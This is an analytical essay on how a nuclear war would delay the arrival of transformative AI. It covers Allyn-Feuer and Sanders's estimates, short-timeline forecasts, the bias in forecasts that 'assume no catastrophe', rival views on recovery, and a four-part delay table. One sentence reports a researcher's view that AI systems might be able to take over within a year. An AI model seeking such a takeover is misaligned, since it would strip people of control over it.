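Allyn-Feuer and Sanders leaned toward somewhat lower odds, but raised them because they expected AI progress to give states new reasons to fight. Nuclear war accounts for less than a quarter of their 30% estimate.

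Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had several reasons to expect a long interruption. A war could destroy fabs, data centers, power stations or the only factory that makes some essential part. It could also stop trade, frighten investors, and put engineers and chips to military use. They thought that losing the thousands of AI experts who live around San Francisco and London could set the field back by years. Even a bloodless occupation of Taiwan would be a disaster for AI. TSMC's chairman at the time, Mark Liu, had warned that nobody could run its fabs by force, because they depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers.

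These are good reasons to expect a delay, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said only that rebuilding could take "many years." Their 70% estimate depends as much on when AI would otherwise arrive as on how much damage the war does. They assumed that if transformative AGI came by 2043, it would probably come in the last five years before that deadline, when even a short interruption would make it miss the deadline.

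A simple calculation shows how short. Suppose AI would otherwise arrive at a random time in the last five of 20 years, and a war starts at a random time in those 20. If the war delays AI by D years, and D is no more than five, the chance that the war comes first and pushes AI past the deadline is

chance = (20² − (20 − D)²) ÷ 200.

A delay of four years gives 72%, so the published 70% is consistent with a typical delay of about that length. It does not support the idea that a nuclear war would stop AI development for decades.

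Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also made a rougher estimate for 2100. They put the chance that war would derail AI at 10%, down from 30% for 2043, and the overall chance of transformative AGI at 41%. They reasoned that a war could stop progress for decades and still leave enough time, so only a lasting inability to build such AI, or a lasting loss of interest in it, would prevent it by 2100. If both estimates are right, at least two thirds of the wars that pushed AI past 2043 would not push it past 2100.

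### If AI arrives much sooner

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advised readers who expected transformative AGI within five or ten years to substantially lower their estimate of the risk from war. Many forecasters now expect something close to that timeline. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's forecast of 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development much. A company with such a system would rather lose all its human researchers than the AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

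Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on a report by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and attributed perhaps 80% of the speedup to AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, their most aggressive model had put the chance of this at less than 4%. Most of their simple extrapolations pointed to the second half of 2027, and one to mid-2028.

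*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers several other forecasters who read the same report differently. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought AI systems might be able to take over within 6 to 12 months, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence by 2030. Many others remained skeptical.

If advanced AI arrives earlier, there is less time for a war to happen first. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the risk of a great-power nuclear war at 10% over 20 years. If that risk is constant, it is about 0.5% a year, or about 1% over the next two years. But it may not stay constant. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, points out that a state falling behind in AI might attack before its rival became too strong to resist, since the rival could not credibly promise restraint. If this made war ten times as likely in any given year, the risk over two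 years would be about 10%.

The comparison is imperfect because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also required cheap robots and a huge expansion of chip production. AI could automate research in 2027 but need years more before it could do most physical work, and a war during those years could still delay transformative AGI as they defined it.

The delay would depend heavily on whether the war came before or after AI could do most AI research. Before that point, survivors would have models that helped researchers but could not replace them, and the deaths of experienced people would slow any return to the frontier. After it, one intact copy of the best model might replace thousands of dead researchers, provided survivors could decrypt it. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training method for such a model, and perhaps the weights. That would spread copies to a second country,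 though that country would probably be in the same war.

Survivors with such a model would still need chips for experiments. How many would depend on whether AI can keep improving its own software without more hardware. If it can, a simple forecasting model by the researcher Tom Davidson, cited by Lifland and colleagues, predicts superintelligence in about a year. In that case, losing the world's chip factories might delay AI very little, as long as a large data center and a copy of the AI model survived together. If better software soon requires much larger experiments, the factories would matter nearly as much as before.

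### Forecasts that assume no catastrophe

People often ask when AI will arrive "assuming no catastrophe," but this assumption biases the answer toward early dates. One forum writer gives the example of a forecaster who thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 100 years, so the average date is 50 years away. The forecaster also thinks a devastating nuclear war is equally likely at any time in the same century, and that whichever happens first will prevent the other.

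Now discard every future in which the war comes first. A future with AGI after 10 years survives 90% of the time, while one with AGI after 90 years survives only 10% of the time. As a fraction of the century, the average date in the remaining futures is

∫₀¹ x(1 − x) dx ÷ ∫₀¹ (1 − x) dx = (1/6) ÷ (1/2) = 1/3,

or 33 years. (The original example calls this the median, but it is the mean. The median is 29 years.) The forecaster has learned nothing new about AI, yet the answer has moved 17 years closer.

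The same rule can produce absurd results. As a hypothetical disaster gets worse, the expected date of AI moves later, until the disaster is bad enough to count as a catastrophe. The forecaster then has to ignore it, and the expected date suddenly becomes earlier. It is better to ask when AI would arrive if catastrophes were impossible, which is probably what most people already take the question to mean.

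Even that version treats war and AI development as separate processes, although military rivalry can hasten both. Militaries funded early computers such as ENIAC, which calculated artillery tables and ran calculations for nuclear weapons research. A world with no risk of war might spend less on AI.

The bias is small for short forecasts. If the risk of war over 20 years is 10%, and AI is equally likely to arrive at any time in that period, the bias moves the average arrival date by only about two months. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders avoided it by estimating the probability of war separately, which is one of the better features of their method.

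### Rival views on the length of the delay

Most of the other published views come from short essays and comments on internet forums, which usually include little calculation. One commenter argued that a nuclear war would not slow AI much if many developed countries survived. In the commenter's view, only attacks on chip factories, data centers, power supplies and concentrations of researchers would slow it much.

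The targets matter, but a war can destroy what AI depends on without being aimed at AI. Many developed countries might survive and still be unable to train a new frontier model for years, because they would lack American data centers and Taiwanese chips.

The same commenter thought a war might even speed up AI development, because governments would see AI as a new means of protection. Cotton-Barratt similarly wrote in a footnote that a nuclear war would not destroy most technological progress and that frightened, hostile survivors would have more reason to rush toward powerful AI. Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013) gives historical support, tracing every nuclear weapons program it discusses to international conflict, from the Manhattan Project, which employed over 130,000 people, to the programs of India, Pakistan and Israel.

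A strong motive is not enough to speed up AI development after a nuclear war. The Manhattan Project ran in a country whose factories were not under attack. A government without electricity or chips could want AI more than ever and still make slower progress. The argument that war would motivate faster development works better for the months before a nuclear exchange, when governments might spend heavily on AI and still have everything they needed to develop it.

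Another commenter expected a nuclear war to delay AI by "mere decades" but gave no breakdown of the estimate. GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015) describes a possible mechanism. Innovative science depends on experienced scientists who pass on unwritten skills, students able to learn from them, inventors who apply the results, and institutions that fund the work. A catastrophe that mostly hit the few regions with all of these could cause a "decades-long stall in scientific progress."

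There is little historical evidence for or against this. GiveWell notes that neither world war seems to have endangered progress, but each killed less than 5% of the world's people. The Black Death killed a far larger share, but it came before rapid progress had begun. Historians also disagree about how robust progress is. Joel Mokyr told GiveWell that modern technology depended on an unusual scientific culture in Europe, while David Christian thought that some form of industrialization was essentially inevitable.

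An estimate of "decades" seems plausible for a return to the frontier after a very destructive war, but it is much too long for running existing models and probably too long for training new ones.

The longest forecasts run to thousands of years. In a debate related to the forum post *Artificial Intelligence as exit strategy from the age of acute existential risk*, one participant predicted that no open society would survive a large nuclear war, and that military rulers would govern an impoverished population for perhaps 2,000 years before anyone could again decide whether to build AGI. The Center on Long-Term Risk quotes the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that humanity could regain its population and productivity within 20,000 years of a collapse. Hanson meant this as reassurance, and assumed that the survivors' growth would be no faster than that of early farmers.

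Survivors of a nuclear war would start with far more than early farmers had, including libraries, tools, livestock and people who had run factories. Argentina, Australia and New Zealand, which could probably feed themselves even in a severe nuclear winter, are all democracies. Technical progress could also continue without open societies, since the Soviet Union built its bomb and its first computer under a dictatorship. Recovery would take millennia only if the collapse were much deeper than most models of nuclear war predict.

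AI progress could instead stop and then jump. If researchers kept finding more efficient training methods during a chip shortage, they could apply years of improvements at once when hardware became available again. For example, if methods became eight times as efficient, the number of chips available before the shortage would do the work of eight times as many.

AI progress is unlikely to jump if survivors have to rebuild chipmaking, because new fabs increase their output over several years and researchers need chips to test their methods. A jump is more plausible after a long blackout. If the United States kept most of its chips but lost its grid for two years, engineers might then restore power to millions of those chips within months, and researchers elsewhere would have spent those two years improving their methods.

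### Whether survivors would want AI

All these estimates assume that survivors would want to resume AI development. Their most likely reason would be military rivalry. Fighting might continue after the main exchange, and even governments at peace would fear another attack. AI could help them find targets, break into enemy computers and design weapons.

However, rivalry would not necessarily push any government back to the pre-war frontier, because each would only need to stay ahead of its enemies. If the neighboring country has 2,000 working AI chips, 5,000 might be enough for a comfortable lead. An arms race between poor countries could therefore produce many new models long before any of them matched the best pre-war model.

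A shortage of skilled workers would be another reason to use AI, but it would not require developing frontier models again either, because existing open-weight models could meet much of the need.

Hunger and poverty would make larger projects less likely. Investors fund frontier AI because they expect customers to buy it. After a nuclear war, few customers would have money for it, so governments would have to fund it.

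Survivors might also ban advanced AI. In a debate about Cotton-Barratt's essay, one reader suggested that people who had lived through such a disaster would try hard to avoid dangerous technology. This seems more likely if they saw the war as an accident than if they blamed an enemy who might attack again. A war over AI could convince people either that AI was too dangerous to build or that it was too important to leave to others.

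A ban on large training runs would be easiest to enforce soon after a war, when only a few sites had enough chips and power. Nobody could enforce a ban on running existing models, because copies would be on hard disks in most countries. If even one major government refused to join or cheated, the others would lose confidence in the agreement. A ban might therefore last only while rebuilding was too expensive anyway.

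### A delay estimate in four parts

A rough estimate of the time until a return to the frontier is

delay = restoring order and power + restarting advanced chipmaking + catching up − time saved by progress on surviving chips.

By the time someone trained a model better than the best pre-war one, AI would be about where it was when the war began. The estimated time from the start of the war to that point is therefore also roughly how far AI would be behind its peacetime path.

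The table applies this to two hypothetical wars. In the limited war, the fighting destroys Taiwan's chip factories and blacks out much of the United States, but most cities survive, the nuclear winter is mild, and South Korea, Japan and Europe keep functioning. In the severe war, cities and industry burn across North America, Russia, China, and much of Europe and East Asia, and several harvests fail. All the inputs are in years and are assumptions for illustration.

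| | Limited: short | Limited: middle | Limited: long | Severe: short | Severe: middle | Severe: long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring order and power | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Restarting advanced chipmaking | 2 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 15 | 25 |
| Catching up | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Time saved on surviving chips | −2.5 | −3 | −1 | −4 | −3 | 0 |
| **Delay** | **1** | **3** | **10** | **10** | **24** | **45** |

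The first two rows follow from how long engineers need to repair grids and build fabs. Catching up takes time because a restarted industry must make enough chips for one enormous training run. To finish a run as large as those of late 2026 in six months, a developer would need

5 × 10²⁷ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 × 180) ≈ 800,000 H100s.

A country making as many AI chips as Huawei did in 2026 could produce the equivalent in about a year, while a country making a tenth as many would take nine years.

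In the limited war, the United States would still have millions of chips, which would save about as much time as restarting chipmaking would add. Once power returned, American companies could train a frontier model without waiting for new fabs. The middle estimate is a three-year delay, close to the four years that would be enough to explain Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 70%.

The time saved is much harder to guess for the severe war. If survivors could keep 20,000 H100s working together, a frontier training run would take them almost 20 years. To finish in one year, they would need methods about 20 times as efficient, which is 4.3 doublings. If efficiency doubled every three years, that would take 13 years of research. With five years to restore order and one for the run, the total would be 19 years, five fewer than the middle estimate. If efficiency doubled only every five years, the total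 would be 28 years, and new chips would probably arrive first.

The severe estimate could be much too long if a single large site survived. The chips in the Johor data center could in theory finish such a run in about eight months. If the site survived and could do this in practice, a return to the frontier might take less than ten years, even with no new fabs.

Adding the delays together overstates the total where work could overlap. For example, engineers could start work on a fab before every city had power. But the worst delays tend to occur together. A long famine would slow grid repairs, chipmaking and research, so the 45-year case is more likely than it would be if the delays were independent.

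The delay also depends on the date of the war. If the compute used for frontier training keeps growing fivefold a year, survivors of a war one year later would need 2.3 more doublings in efficiency with the same 20,000 chips. At one doubling every three years, that would add seven years to the delay. They would probably have more and better chips, which would offset part of this, and a copy of a model that could do AI research might offset much more.
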